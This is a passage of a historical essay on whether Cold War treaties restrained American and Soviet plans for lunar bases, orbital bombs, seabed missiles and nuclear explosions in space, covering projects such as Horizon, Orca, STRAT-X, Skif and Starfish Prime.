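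| Project A119 | June 1959 | Air Force leaders judged the risks greater than the benefits, apparently in 1959 | More than 7 years |

Fred Borch, a retired Army officer, argues in Defense Media Network's *Project Horizon* that the treaty was the most important reason why the Army has no base on the Moon. He also mentions technical difficulty, expense and the growing war in Vietnam. But the Army had given up Horizon by 1960, before the treaty was signed or the war escalated. Officials probably did not drop Horizon in expectation of a treaty either, because President Eisenhower proposed extending the Antarctic principles to space only later in 1960, when NASA already had the report.

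Buono has a better argument for the importance of politics. He accepts that cost and engineering problems helped defeat the military's plans for space, but he considers political and ethical objections "equally damning." Many Americans in and out of government already believed that space should stay free of war, and the United States was competing with the Soviet Union to look like the better guide to humanity's future. Weapons in space would have damaged that image. They would also have endangered America's reconnaissance satellites, which Washington valued much more. To win acceptance for satellites that passed over other countries, American officials wanted to present them as passive and keep them distinct from aggressive military projects.

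This explains a good deal about American policy on space weapons, including studies of bombs in Earth orbit, but the evidence that politics mattered as much as cost is weaker for lunar bases. Buono himself writes that these projects never got past preliminary investigation and then "wasted away in neglect." The government could have rejected a lunar base without any ethical objection, because it would have cost billions and done less than satellites and submarines. Still, DuBridge objected on both practical and political grounds. He thought a lunar outpost had no military value and would probably provoke conflict with the Soviet Union.

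Even if Buono is right about the weight of politics, the 1967 treaty did not stop the lunar bases. The same wish to keep weapons out of space would have helped to end the plans and then to produce the treaty. By early 1964 an interagency group was advising President Johnson that no one could be sure the Soviet Union would pursue military uses of space, and that people had probably written too much about space as the high ground of future wars. When the treaty was signed three years later, its ban on lunar bases codified disinterest, at least on the American side, because Johnson's government was not trying to build any.

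### Whether the ban could bind later

Borch's claim is more plausible for the years after 1967. He writes that a military presence on the Moon remains impossible because the treaty is still in force. That is too strong, since a party can withdraw on one year's notice, but the ban could still make the earlier cancellations harder to reverse.

The treaty bans military bases on the Moon but does not stop a government from developing the ability to build one. The notice period for withdrawal would add very little delay. Horizon's planners allowed more than seven years between their report and a working outpost of 12 men. A government on a similar schedule could develop the rockets and living quarters in a civilian program, then give notice of withdrawal a year before its soldiers took over. Horizon's plans were easy to adapt for civilian use. The Army could revise its report for a civilian mission,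 and von Braun's team later used some of the ideas in the Apollo program.

A political penalty is more likely to matter. No government could hide a program of roughly 149 launches, so rivals would have years to protest or prepare a response. If the base looked civilian, however, they might see all the construction and still misjudge its purpose. Publicly withdrawing from the treaty would remove that doubt, giving a government good reason to stay in. This is a possible source of lock-in.

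How much the penalty matters also depends on why a government wants the base. Cheaper rockets would make a missile base less expensive, but the Moon would be just as far away and submarines would still do the job better, so the treaty has almost no effect on plans for such a base. Horizon's aim of protecting American interests on the Moon is different, because its value depends on who else is there. In 1959 there were no people or equipment on the Moon to protect. A state that one day had both, with a rival's outpost nearby, might want soldiers there for purposes that neither Polaris nor a satellite could serve, and the ban would then forbid something it wanted. The American plans of 1959 to 1961 provide no test of this, because all of them were dropped before the treaty existed.

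## American assessments of bombs in orbit

A bomb in Earth orbit was always a more practical idea than a missile base on the Moon. American officials considered it repeatedly between 1946 and 1963, but most decided against it.

### Judgments from 1946 to 1958

The Douglas Aircraft Company made the first serious study in 1946, for the Army Air Forces. *Space Weapons* (Preston, Johnson and colleagues, 2002) describes its design for an experimental satellite of about 500 pounds, which Douglas expected to cost $150 million over five years. The engineers thought the satellite could be used as a weapon if a controller brought it down on a target, but that satellites would be much more useful for reconnaissance, weather prediction, navigation and communications. This satellite could hardly have carried an atomic bomb, since the one dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 weighed about 10,000 pounds.

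Weight was still the main objection in 1949, when the RAND Corporation, a research organization that began as part of Douglas, held a three-day conference on unconventional weapons. According to Buono's *The Province of All Mankind*, the participants agreed that no rocket of the day could lift an atomic warhead into orbit. This objection would no longer apply once rockets became more powerful and warheads lighter. James Lipp, the head of RAND's missile division, also said at the conference that satellites differed from other weapons because their main purpose was not destruction.

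The National Security Council made a more lasting objection in 1955. It conceded that a large satellite could guide a missile to a target on Earth but concluded that this would "always be a poor choice for the purpose." The Council had a political reason to call satellites harmless. According to Preston and colleagues, a government panel had recommended that year that the United States launch a satellite to set a legal precedent for the reconnaissance satellites it hoped to fly over other countries later. The evaluation staff of the Air Force's Air University, which had no such political concern, found in 1956 that bombardment from satellites had significant advantages over ballistic missiles.

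After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, proposals for space weapons multiplied. In a public report in 1958, President Eisenhower's science advisers called such weapons "clumsy and ineffective ways of doing a job" and wrote that even the more sober proposals did not stand up to close examination.

That same year, two Air Force generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, urged the Pentagon to begin research on orbital bombardment immediately. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Air Force it was "out of line" and forbade it to consider bombardment in its future plans. LeMay and Putt protested that the Soviet Union might explore the idea, but Quarles would not change his mind. The Air Force also stopped calling its satellite program a "Weapons System" at the request of the Pentagon's new research agency. The agency's director,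 Roy Johnson, wanted to give other governments less reason to protest when American satellites passed overhead.

Quarles's order shows that his civilian colleagues did not want the weapon but that some generals did, since otherwise he would not have needed to forbid it. The order did not end the studies. In June 1958 a subcommittee of the National Security Council still listed bombardment satellites among the government's space development programs, and RAND studied them in detail until 1960.

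### The case for the weapon

The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Division in Los Angeles commissioned several studies with titles such as "Strategic Orbital System" and "Earth Satellite Weapon System." Most are still secret, so historians can tell that the Air Force was interested but not how much money or effort it was ready to commit. Buono finds that the American weapon never got past the design stage.

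In a report for a U.S. House committee, RAND's Robert Buchheim showed that bombs in orbit could work, but not that anyone needed them. A bomb released from a satellite stays in orbit until a rocket slows it down. Buchheim acknowledged that bringing a warhead straight down would take a prohibitive amount of propulsion, but he wrote that if it could descend gradually over several thousand miles, the problem became "an entirely reasonable one." He added that ground stations could control unmanned satellites and that a crew in orbit might even steer a warhead to a moving target.

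Supporters said that orbiting warheads could reach their targets within minutes and would need fewer people and ground installations than bombers or missiles. The journalist Frank Bristow argued that if some weapons were safe from surprise attack in orbit, American leaders would have time to check an alarm before firing. Two Air Force majors remarked that if Americans spent as large a share of their income as the ancient Egyptians had, they could put the pyramids into orbit. Even if the country could afford orbital weapons, that was no reason to choose them over cheaper missiles.

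Schelling, the arms control theorist, made a more careful argument. He thought that adding bombardment satellites to bombers, submarines and land-based missiles might make Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, less sure of getting away with a surprise attack, though he did not expect the satellites to replace those forces. If they made Khrushchev less sure, a ban would have a disadvantage, and Schelling accused people who rejected the satellites without considering this of "intellectual laziness." They had made keeping bombs out of space a test of whether the superpowers took disarmament seriously. Schelling compared this to giving up smoking for one's health, and then sticking to the resolution after learning that smoking was healthy.

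The weakness in his case is that the United States already had missile submarines, so another secure force would have added less than the first. Soviet leaders might also have seen warheads in orbit as preparation for an American surprise attack, and so had a reason to fire early in a crisis. Schelling did not rule out a ban. According to Preston and colleagues, he suggested in 1963 that governments could agree to treat bombardment satellites as unacceptable, if only to show their commitment to arms control.

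### Why a missile on land did the job better

A satellite at an altitude of 200 kilometers circles the Earth in about 88 minutes. In that time the Earth turns about 22 degrees beneath it, so each time the satellite crosses the equator going north, it does so roughly 2,500 kilometers farther west. It completes some 16 orbits a day, and most of them pass far from any given target.

To have a chance to hit Moscow from orbit every half hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, the United States would need about 34 well-spaced satellites. This assumes that each satellite passes over the poles and that its warhead can steer up to 500 kilometers to either side of its path. The warhead can then reach a strip 1,000 kilometers wide, and successive paths are about 1,400 kilometers apart at Moscow's latitude. A satellite's northbound passes therefore provide on average 1,000/1,400,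 or about 0.7, chances a day to hit Moscow, and its southbound passes provide another 0.7. A chance every half hour is 48 a day, which requires 48/1.4, or about 34, satellites.

If each warhead could steer five times as far, about seven satellites would be enough, but turning that sharply takes a great deal of fuel. Preston and colleagues estimate that about six conventional weapons must be in orbit to keep one within ten minutes of a target. They also estimate that each weapon needs more propulsion than an intercontinental missile with the same payload, and that the extra propulsion is comparable to that needed to launch the payload a second time to medium range. A missile in its silo is always within reach of its target, and technicians can repair it.

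A commander who wanted to strike many Soviet targets at once would find most of the force out of position. Satellites out of reach of Moscow might be within reach of somewhere else, which would help a government that wanted to be able to hit one of many possible targets at any time.

Preston and colleagues write that an orbital system would also have been less accurate than ballistic missiles, given the guidance available in the 1960s. A low satellite passes over more than 7 kilometers of ground every second, so firing the braking rocket one second late would move the point of impact by that distance.

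Command would also have been harder. An unmanned satellite would depend on radio for its orders, and an enemy might jam the signal. If its controllers lost contact, they could neither use the nuclear weapon nor recover it.

People disagreed more about how vulnerable orbiting bombs would be. Supporters thought satellites in varied orbits would be difficult to find and attack. Preston and colleagues agree that distance gives space weapons some protection, but point out that stable orbits are observable and predictable. An enemy who had tracked a satellite would know when it was coming back, and the satellite would have to burn fuel to change its path.

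### Fear of a Soviet system

Soviet leaders encouraged Americans to worry about bombs in orbit. In August 1960 the Soviet Union recovered a five-ton satellite carrying dogs, rats and other specimens from orbit, within seven miles of the intended spot. General Putt concluded that the Soviet Union could deliver nuclear weapons from satellites to any place on Earth. In December 1961 Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union could send up "other payloads" and land them wherever it wanted.

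Putt had wanted an American program. The intelligence agencies, which had less at stake, were calmer in their 1962 estimate of the Soviet space program. They thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to pursue orbital weapons with the technology available. They expected such weapons to remain worse than intercontinental missiles in accuracy, reaction time, choice of targets and vulnerability until the end of the decade. But they also thought Moscow might launch a bombardment satellite as propaganda, and that a developmental system could appear as early as 1965. They described their ability to identify Soviet military space programs as "poor." Soviet designers had already begun work on an orbital missile in 1961.

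President Kennedy could therefore worry about a Soviet bomb in orbit without believing that it was a good weapon. Gallagher and Steinbruner write that he wanted to avoid the political problems of Soviet nuclear weapons constantly passing overhead. A single satellite would have been enough to cause them.

### The choice to accept a ban without inspection

In May 1962 Kennedy ordered a review of the government's position on space negotiations, citing first the need to protect satellite reconnaissance, according to the text in FAS's *National Security Action Memorandums (NSAM)*. The resulting interagency committee had to respond to a Canadian proposal for a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space. It recommended firm opposition because the proposal did not provide for inspection.

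Insisting on inspection would also have caused problems for the United States. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) explains that defense officials feared foreign inspectors would learn about American spy satellites. Inspectors might also have missed a small warhead before launch, and the United States had no means of detecting one in orbit.

In July, Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection for every subject. He also ordered a study of a declaratory ban, in which each side would state its intentions and monitor the other using its own means.

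On September 5, 1962, Roswell Gilpatric, who now held Quarles's old post, announced that the United States had no program to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He said that either superpower could do so but that it was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. He argued that an American program would be the greatest possible stimulus to a Soviet one, but said the United States would not hesitate to follow if the Soviet Union went first.

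The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, still opposed the ban. They expected that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines, and that a ban would hamper other military work in space. They did not want to set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and they feared that Moscow would secretly develop a weapon while the United States did not. Kennedy overruled them on October 2. On October 17, during the Cuban missile crisis, American officials approached the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who made any ban conditional on the removal of American bases in Europe and Asia.

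In response to the crisis, American officials spent the spring of 1963 making contingency plans for Soviet bombs in orbit, and that August Kennedy gave top priority to Program 437, an Air Force anti-satellite missile. The crisis also led him to renew the search for agreements. In September a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, privately told the State Department's Raymond Garthoff that Moscow had been very wary of inspection. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on it, and Gromyko soon told the United Nations that the Soviet government was ready for a ban.

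Kennedy's senior advisers settled the American position on October 8. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, is useful evidence because the discussion was secret. The Joint Chiefs, who had complained in 1962 that the ban lacked inspection, now opposed any inspection. They also wanted to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit, apparently for defense against missiles. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department admitted that nobody had a clear idea why this was necessary. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said that the United States should not enter the arrangement if it could not confirm that the ban covered all nuclear weapons. The Chiefs' representative agreed, which suggests that the Chiefs probably did not value the project highly.

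Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said he could accept a ban without inspection because he expected only a small number of objects in orbit and would worry if there were 100 to 500. The orbital geometry that made bombardment satellites inefficient also made a large force of them hard to hide. Counting objects would not have revealed one or two bombs disguised as ordinary satellites, but these would have added little to an attack by hundreds of missiles.

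The advisers chose a General Assembly resolution instead of a treaty. Kennedy thought it would avoid problems with Congress, and Rusk reminded his colleagues that a resolution was not binding. They agreed to make a public statement that would let the United States later reopen the question of verification or withdraw. On October 17, 1963, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or install them on celestial bodies.

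### Which game fits

The resolution stopped no American program, and Gilpatric had announced the policy of not placing bombs in orbit a year earlier. It did require the Joint Chiefs to give up a future option, a larger concession than the 1967 ban on lunar bases required of anyone, but they dropped their main reservation in a single meeting. The sacrifice was small because American demand for the weapon was weak.

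This resembles the game of no interest, in which a government would let its rival waste money, except that Kennedy's government did not want to let the Soviet Union go ahead. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy had created in 1961, feared that bombs in orbit would lead to weapons for attacking them, then to countermeasures, and so on in a contest that neither side could control. Mutual fear better describes that wider contest. The State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, written by officials from several agencies from the viewpoint of 1963, recommended keeping weapons of mass destruction out of space "so long as the USSR refrains from deploying such weapons."

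It is less clear that the United States would have answered a Soviet bombardment satellite with one of its own. Gilpatric said it would, but he was trying to deter Moscow. The known American preparations were for shooting down Soviet satellites. If the United States would have relied on interceptors, it would not have put bombs in orbit whatever Moscow did, but it would still have gained from a ban that kept Soviet bombs out. In that case, the resolution could have restrained only the Soviet side, and American papers cannot show whether it did.

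The planners also considered the possibility that the United States would invent an orbital weapon that shifted the military balance radically in its favor. They did not foresee one, but wrote that the government should consider deploying such a weapon if no binding international agreement prohibited it. Resolution 1884 left that option open, but the Outer Space Treaty closed it in 1967. The treaty's ban on bombs in orbit could therefore have restrained the United States if it had later invented such a weapon.

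## Ocean-floor missile studies

A government could put a nuclear missile on the ocean floor by building a silo into the seabed or anchoring a sealed capsule to it. General Dynamics, an American defense contractor, worked on a project called Orca in the 1960s, according to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), a review of places to keep long-range missiles, describes a system of that name. The Navy would anchor capsules to the coastal seabed and leave them dormant for months. When it received a sonar signal, a capsule would float to the surface, throw off its upper part and launch its missile.

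The Navy had already shown that a rocket could take off from the water. In March 1960 its Project Hydra launched a 150-pound rocket at Point Mugu, California. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* (1981) reports more than fifty successful launches before the Navy canceled the project in 1965. Hydra's floating rockets were not seabed weapons, but a capsule that rose from the bottom would have launched its missile in much the same way.

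Seabed basing had its best chance in STRAT-X, a study that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, ordered in November 1966. He wanted weapons that could survive a larger Soviet missile force and get past Soviet missile defenses. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization close to the Pentagon, reviewed about 125 ways to base missiles. FAS's *ULMS* mentions platforms on the seabed, perhaps in Hudson Bay, among alternatives that "ranged from the sublime to the ridiculous." Nine concepts received detailed study. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRAT-X* (2010) lists all nine, which include submarines, surface ships, trucks, aircraft and canals, but nothing on the ocean floor.

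Politics probably did not keep seabed missiles off that list. The Pentagon told the analysts to ignore "political influences" and to judge each system mainly by what it cost to deliver a surviving payload. It excluded bombers and orbital weapons from the study but allowed underwater systems. But the precise reasons for rejecting the seabed platforms are uncertain, because most of the study's twenty volumes were still secret when the National Security Archive (2010) described its efforts to obtain them.

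The institute finished its study in August 1967, the same month that Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the United Nations to reserve the seabed for peaceful purposes. The superpowers did not submit draft treaties until 1969, so the Seabed Treaty cannot be the reason the analysts passed over the ocean floor.

### The "Operation Desktop" allegation

Tony Hodges, who ran a Hawaiian environmental group called Life of the Land, claimed that the United States had gone much further. *20,000 Megatons* (1976) reports his case. Citing confidential sources at Lockheed, Westinghouse and RAND, Hodges said the Navy had begun experimental deployments as early as 1971 under the code name Operation Desktop. He also thought the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship supposedly built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine for the CIA, had really been installing missile silos in the summer of 1974.

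Hodges argued that the ship's hull was too small to hold the submarine, but even if he was right, this would not show that the ship had installed a silo. The experts he named supported only the weaker claim that seabed missiles were feasible. Kosta Tsipis, a missile analyst at MIT, said they were "absolutely possible." John Craven, a former chief scientist of the Navy's strategic systems projects, told Hodges that the data needed to choose sites already existed for most of the possible locations. The Navy said that its investigations "never went beyond the talking stage." Hodges also suspected the government of experimenting with devices to cause earthquakes and tidal waves, which weakens his credibility.

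Craven said in the interview that large-scale collection of the data began in 1968, through a scientific drilling program that his colleagues partly directed. If so, someone in the Navy may have stayed interested in seabed sites after STRAT-X and during the treaty negotiations. But Hodges is the only source for the interview, and a survey of possible sites, like the Army's drawings of a Moon base, falls far short of a weapons program.

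### Why submarines did the job better

A missile in a capsule needs no crew and no submarine, and the Department of Defense rated Orca's cost as low. Orca's other features compared badly with a missile submarine's.

| | Capsule on the seabed | Missile submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Silent, but active sonar can find it | Makes some noise, but can be very quiet |
| Mobility | None | Keeps moving over a large area |
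| Communication | Any reply to a signal may reveal its position | The crew can receive orders without replying |
| Maintenance | Nobody can test it without the same risk | Technicians look after the missiles at sea |
| Seizure by an enemy | Nobody is there to prevent it | A crew guards the missiles |
| Cost | Low | High |

Mobility matters most, because an enemy can gradually map the positions of capsules that never move. Suppose Soviet ships could search 1 percent of the relevant area each day and detected everything they passed. After 100 days they would have a complete chart of the capsules, which they could use whenever they chose. A submarine moving at random through the same area would have about a 37 percent chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of escaping detection for all 100 days. Even if the ships did find it, it would move on and they would soon have to find it again. On any given day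 they would have a 1 percent chance of knowing where a particular submarine was, and only a 1 in 10,000 chance of knowing where two were at once.

Soviet crews could have charted the fixed capsules more accurately over time, even if their sonar missed some and the Navy scattered decoys among them. They could not have done the same with submarines, which move. A crew that found a capsule could also have destroyed it or tried to take the missile back to the Soviet Union.

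The STRAT-X analysts wanted a slow, cheap and extremely quiet submarine that carried its missiles in canisters outside the hull. The crew would release a canister and let it drift away before the missile fired, so that Soviet forces could not trace the missile's path back to the submarine. The design kept the seabed concept's idea of launching from a capsule but put the capsules on a moving submarine. The Navy later decided that missiles outside the hull might bring too many unknown problems, and it built the Trident submarine with its missiles inside. It would probably not have considered unattended capsules on the ocean floor any safer.

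A fixed capsule had one technical advantage, which was accuracy. Engineers could survey its position on the seabed in advance, and a missile is more accurate when its guidance system starts from a precisely known position. This mattered little in 1967 because STRAT-X was mainly about retaliation against Soviet cities and industry, which almost any American warhead could hit accurately enough.

### What each side wanted from the treaty

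On March 18, 1969, the Soviet Union submitted its draft treaty, which would have banned every military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles from shore. The ban was broader than the Americans wanted and would have made them remove the listening devices they had fixed to the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines. The offer is therefore weak evidence about Soviet interest in seabed missiles. Without Soviet planning papers, nobody can tell whether Moscow made it because it had no plans for such missiles or because it would gladly have given them up to get the American devices removed.

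In April, two National Security Council staff members wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, about how to respond to the Soviet draft. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* reported that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency considered an American draft the only effective answer to the "unacceptable" Soviet one. The draft that the United States submitted on May 22 banned only weapons of mass destruction, and only beyond three miles from shore. American officials were therefore trying to protect a system they already used, as well as to ban weapons they did not have on the seabed.

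The Pentagon also cared about distances from the coast because of separate talks, in which the United States was prepared to accept 12-mile territorial waters if ships kept the right to pass through straits. A Pentagon memorandum in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972* calls success in those talks "very important to DOD." Officials may have feared that conceding 12 miles for the seabed would weaken their position on the straits. An article in the final treaty says that the treaty does not affect any government's position on the law of the sea.

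By October the superpowers had compromised. The United States accepted a 12-mile limit, and the Soviet Union accepted a ban that covered only weapons of mass destruction. Barry (1972) subtitled his *Naval War College Review* article, *The Seabed Arms Control Issue 1967-1971*, "A Superpower Symbiosis." The phrase fits the bargain, since both governments kept their missile submarines, the United States kept its listening devices, and each could still put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its own coast. Conventional mines and other non-nuclear military equipment remained legal even beyond that limit. The Outer Space Treaty had similarly allowed ordinary military satellites.

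That month, TIME magazine ranked the proposal well below the 1963 test ban and pointed out that it "would not beach missile-carrying submarines." The negotiators in Geneva claimed to have rescued two-thirds of the Earth's surface from the arms race, and TIME replied that people live on the other third. This criticism is fair as a judgment of how much the treaty reduced the danger of nuclear war, but it does not quite address Nixon's claim, which was only that a treaty would stop an arms race before it started.

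Barry gives some reason to take Nixon's claim seriously. He wrote that stronger materials and nuclear power could lead to submarines that worked for long periods at 20,000 feet. A government that did not want seabed missiles in 1969 could still worry about what a rival might later do with such technology. But neither the STRAT-X results nor the American negotiating papers show that Washington thought a race was about to begin.

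Canada and Italy complained that only the superpowers had the means to inspect the ocean floor. The American delegation answered that any installation for nuclear weapons would be large and hard to build in secret, and that nobody would break the treaty for one or two weapons. That argument is a little awkward, because a seabed missile is worth having only if the enemy can't find it. The ban would therefore be easy to verify only against poor weapons, and a violation with well-hidden capsules might escape notice. The Americans could reasonably reply that a ship lowering missiles into the sea is easier to spot than a missile already on the bottom.

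### The MX reviews of 1980 and 1981

By 1980 American planners expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy missiles in silos, so they were looking for a safer place to base a large new missile, the MX. The Department of Defense reviewed thirty options, including Orca, which would have put the missiles on the ocean floor. It listed two major drawbacks to Orca: nobody could check the missiles without revealing where they were, and placing them there would violate treaties. It also listed several major advantages, including low cost and isolation from the public.

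The best evidence that the Seabed Treaty had some lock-in effect dates from nine years after its signing. Officials evaluating a cheap weapon that could lie hidden for months named the treaty as one of the two main reasons against it, and the discussion of Orca puts that reason first.

Yet Orca would have been a doubtful choice even without a treaty. The department called it "intrinsically unreliable," since operators could not regularly test a missile that had to stay silent. A president who ordered retaliation would not have known how many of the capsules still worked. The department also warned that an enemy could find the missiles by sonar and capture them.

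Hydra missiles would have floated instead of resting on the ocean floor, and the department raised no treaty objection to them. It still found four major faults: enemy ships could follow and destroy the missiles, or steal them, the system depended on warning of an attack, and a false alarm could scatter nuclear weapons across the sea. Hydra is a useful comparison for Orca, though an imperfect one because the department did not count detection or theft among Orca's major faults. Without the treaty, Orca would have had only one major fault, so the legal objection may have mattered more to Orca than the similar objection did to orbital basing, which had three other major faults.

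The United States could have tried to avoid the treaty by keeping Orca within 12 miles of its coast, but that strip was a poor place to hide missiles. Along 1,000 miles of coast, it covers 12,000 square miles, while the department estimated that each Trident submarine on patrol had about a million square miles to itself. The department also warned that a few nuclear explosions in deep water next to the continental shelf could severely damage objects on the shelf. SALT II, an arms agreement that the superpowers signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, would have ended the coastal exemption by banning fixed missile launchers on the seabed even in coastal waters.

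The next review began in March 1981, when Reagan's secretary of defense appointed a panel under Charles Townes to reconsider the MX. The Heritage Foundation lists a revival of Hydra and a fleet of small submarines among the sea-based schemes before the panel. John Draim, Hydra's former project director, had campaigned publicly for the system and won the support of two retired admirals and a former secretary of defense. Neither scheme would have put missiles on the ocean floor. Perhaps nobody promoted seabed missiles because the treaty banned them, as Dodge's account of American planning would suggest. But planners also had good practical reasons to avoid them, so the treaty probably reinforced a decision they would have made anyway.

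### Russia's reported Skif missile

Russia may since have regained interest in seabed missiles. In May 2026 the German public broadcasters WDR and NDR published an investigation of a Russian project called Skif. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's secret "Skythen" project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* says the reporters used satellite images, Russian scientific databases, historical documents and interviews with officers and experts. They described Skif as a modified version of the Sineva, a missile that Russian submarines already carry, with a range of several thousand kilometers. Western intelligence services have been watching the *Zvezdochka*, a ship with heavy cranes based at Severodvinsk on the White Sea, because they suspect it is being used for the project.

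Reports on Skif differ on whether it has been tested and what kind of weapon it is. Ukrinform's *Russia reportedly developing secret project to deploy nuclear missiles on seabed* says that early tests may have taken place several years ago, while RBC-Ukraine, summarizing the same investigation, says that they did. www1.ru (2025), a Russian news site, describes a sealed container that a submarine drops onto the seabed, where it can wait for months. Sutton's *Russian Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear-Powered Nuclear-Armed Autonomous Torpedo* instead lists Skif as a seabed-launched version of the Poseidon torpedo. The reports suggest that Russia has worked on a seabed weapon, but they do not establish that it has deployed one.

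Whether Skif would breach the Seabed Treaty depends largely on where Russia puts it. Placing a nuclear-armed Skif on the ocean floor beyond the 12-mile zone would be a clear violation, and so would placing an empty launcher there if it was designed specifically for nuclear weapons. The same missile within 12 miles of the Russian coast would be legal under the treaty. *Rusi žele nuklearne rakete na dnu mora* (Sulimanec, 2026) reports that Helge Adrians, a German naval officer, expects Russia to lower the containers to the seabed in the Russian Arctic. From coastal waters there, Skif could threaten much of Europe, since it has a range of several thousand kilometers. The boundary may itself be disputed. TIME noted in 1969 that Moscow claimed parts of the White Sea as its own and that the negotiators had not settled whether the treaty applied to them.

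Guarded Arctic waters would also make the missiles harder for foreign ships to find or steal, which answers part of the Pentagon's case against Orca. If Russia keeps Skif near its coast, the reason may therefore be protection rather than the treaty. If Russia puts nuclear-armed missiles farther out, the treaty will have failed to restrain a party that later wanted the weapons it bans.

Other governments would have few formal means of stopping such a deployment. NTI's *Seabed Treaty* explains that a party may observe suspicious activities, ask for consultations and seek agreement on an inspection. If doubts remain, the party may take the matter to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The parties have held no review conference since 1989. The best public evidence about Skif currently comes from people watching a ship, which fits the American negotiators' argument that installing such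 weapons would be hard to hide.

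## Nuclear tests in space and nuclear anti-satellite weapons

Historians can compare what governments did before and after a treaty in the case of nuclear explosions in space, which they cannot do for the American Moon bases and orbiting bombs, because those were only ever plans. The United States and the Soviet Union both set off nuclear explosions in space between 1958 and 1962, and neither has done so since signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. But the United States went on deploying nuclear anti-satellite weapons, which the treaty did not forbid.

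### Argus

In 1957 Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, was designing a fusion reactor that would hold energetic electrons between magnetic "mirrors." After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, he thought of a defense against Soviet missiles based on the same principle. The Earth's magnetic field also has a mirror near each pole, so he expected electrons from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere to bounce between them and form a shell around the planet. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, he hoped the shell would disable missiles passing through it.

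President Eisenhower approved the experiment, Project Argus, in March 1958. The organizers had to hurry because by August the United States had announced that it would stop nuclear testing at the end of October. A Navy task force of nine ships launched three small nuclear weapons over the South Atlantic on August 27, August 30 and September 6. *Shooting Down a "Star"* (Chun 2000) gives the yield of the first as two kilotons. Measurements from the satellite Explorer 4 confirmed that the magnetic field had trapped the electrons. In November James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, reported that such electrons might damage electronics in space, disrupt radio and make the region temporarily lethal to people.

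Officials evidently wanted these results, since they rushed to get them before a halt they expected to comply with. There is no such clear evidence that officials wanted any of the lunar or seabed plans.

### Starfish Prime and the Soviet K tests

In 1962 the United States tried again with a weapon several hundred times as powerful. The first attempt, on June 20, failed when the rocket broke apart and dropped radioactive debris on its launch site, Johnston Island in the central Pacific, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Going Nuclear Over the Pacific*. The second, Starfish Prime, exploded on July 9 at an altitude of about 400 kilometers with a yield of 1.4 megatons. Porteous dates the test to July 8, probably because it was still 11 p.m. that day in Honolulu.

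Gamma rays from such an explosion knock electrons out of the air in the upper atmosphere, and the sudden movement of these electrons produces an electromagnetic pulse that can drive a current through long wires on the ground. In Hawaii, more than 700 miles away, the pulse put out hundreds of streetlights and caused widespread telephone failures, according to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*. Chun writes that it knocked out electrical systems throughout Hawaii, while *Military Spaceflight Part 8* (2024), on the military history blog Naval Gazing, says it put out only a few streetlights. Buono describes intermediate damage, with blown fuses, ringing burglar alarms and the loss of some radio and telephone service.

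The Soviet Union ran its own series, the K tests, while developing a missile defense called System A. Its engineers thought they needed nuclear warheads to destroy incoming missiles, but worried that the explosions would also disable the defense's electronics. The Soviets exploded two 1.2-kiloton weapons on October 27, 1961, and a 300-kiloton weapon on October 22, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. In the 1962 test they also launched two long-range missiles toward the debris. Buono writes that the pulse fused 350 miles of telephone lines and started a fire that burned down a power plant.

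Buono dates the next Soviet test to October 26, but it must have been October 28. *The Man-Made Radiation Belts*, a paper by Hess from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, reports that the satellite Explorer 15 recorded the new electrons, and NASA launched that satellite only on October 27. Hess also lists a Soviet explosion on November 1 that created another radiation belt. Buono counts four Soviet and five American tests in space. The November explosion would make five Soviet tests, but any such total depends on where space begins, because the United States exploded two more weapons that autumn at about 62 miles, the conventional boundary.

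### How an explosion disables a satellite

Most of the lasting damage begins when uranium nuclei split inside the bomb. Each nucleus breaks into two unstable fragments, which together give off about six fast electrons as they decay into stable forms. Hess estimates that the debris expands at around 500 kilometers per second, so the fragments can release electrons far from the explosion.

The Earth's magnetic field traps these electrons because its lines converge near the poles, which turns each electron back about once a second. The electrons also drift around the Earth in about an hour, so they soon form a belt.

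This belt does the most damage to a satellite's solar cells, which lose voltage as electrons strike them. Hess writes that an ordinary power supply fails when the cells' output drops to about 80 percent of its designed value. For the cells on the British-American satellite Ariel, that drop took roughly 10<sup>13</sup> electrons per square centimeter. In the most intense part of the Starfish belt, about 10<sup>9</sup> electrons struck each square centimeter every second, so the cells would last 10<sup>4</sup> seconds, or a little under three hours. A satellite that spent 2 percent of its time there would last about six days, and Ariel stopped transmitting after about a week.

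These figures also show why Christofilos's shell would have made a poor missile defense. A warhead that spent ten minutes in the most intense part of the Starfish belt would receive only about 6 percent of the dose that disabled Ariel, and it has no solar cells. A satellite is more vulnerable because it passes through the belt repeatedly. But the belt takes a long time to disable even a satellite, and a bomb in orbit could reach its target well before then. An interceptor would have to explode close to the bomb to stop it in time.

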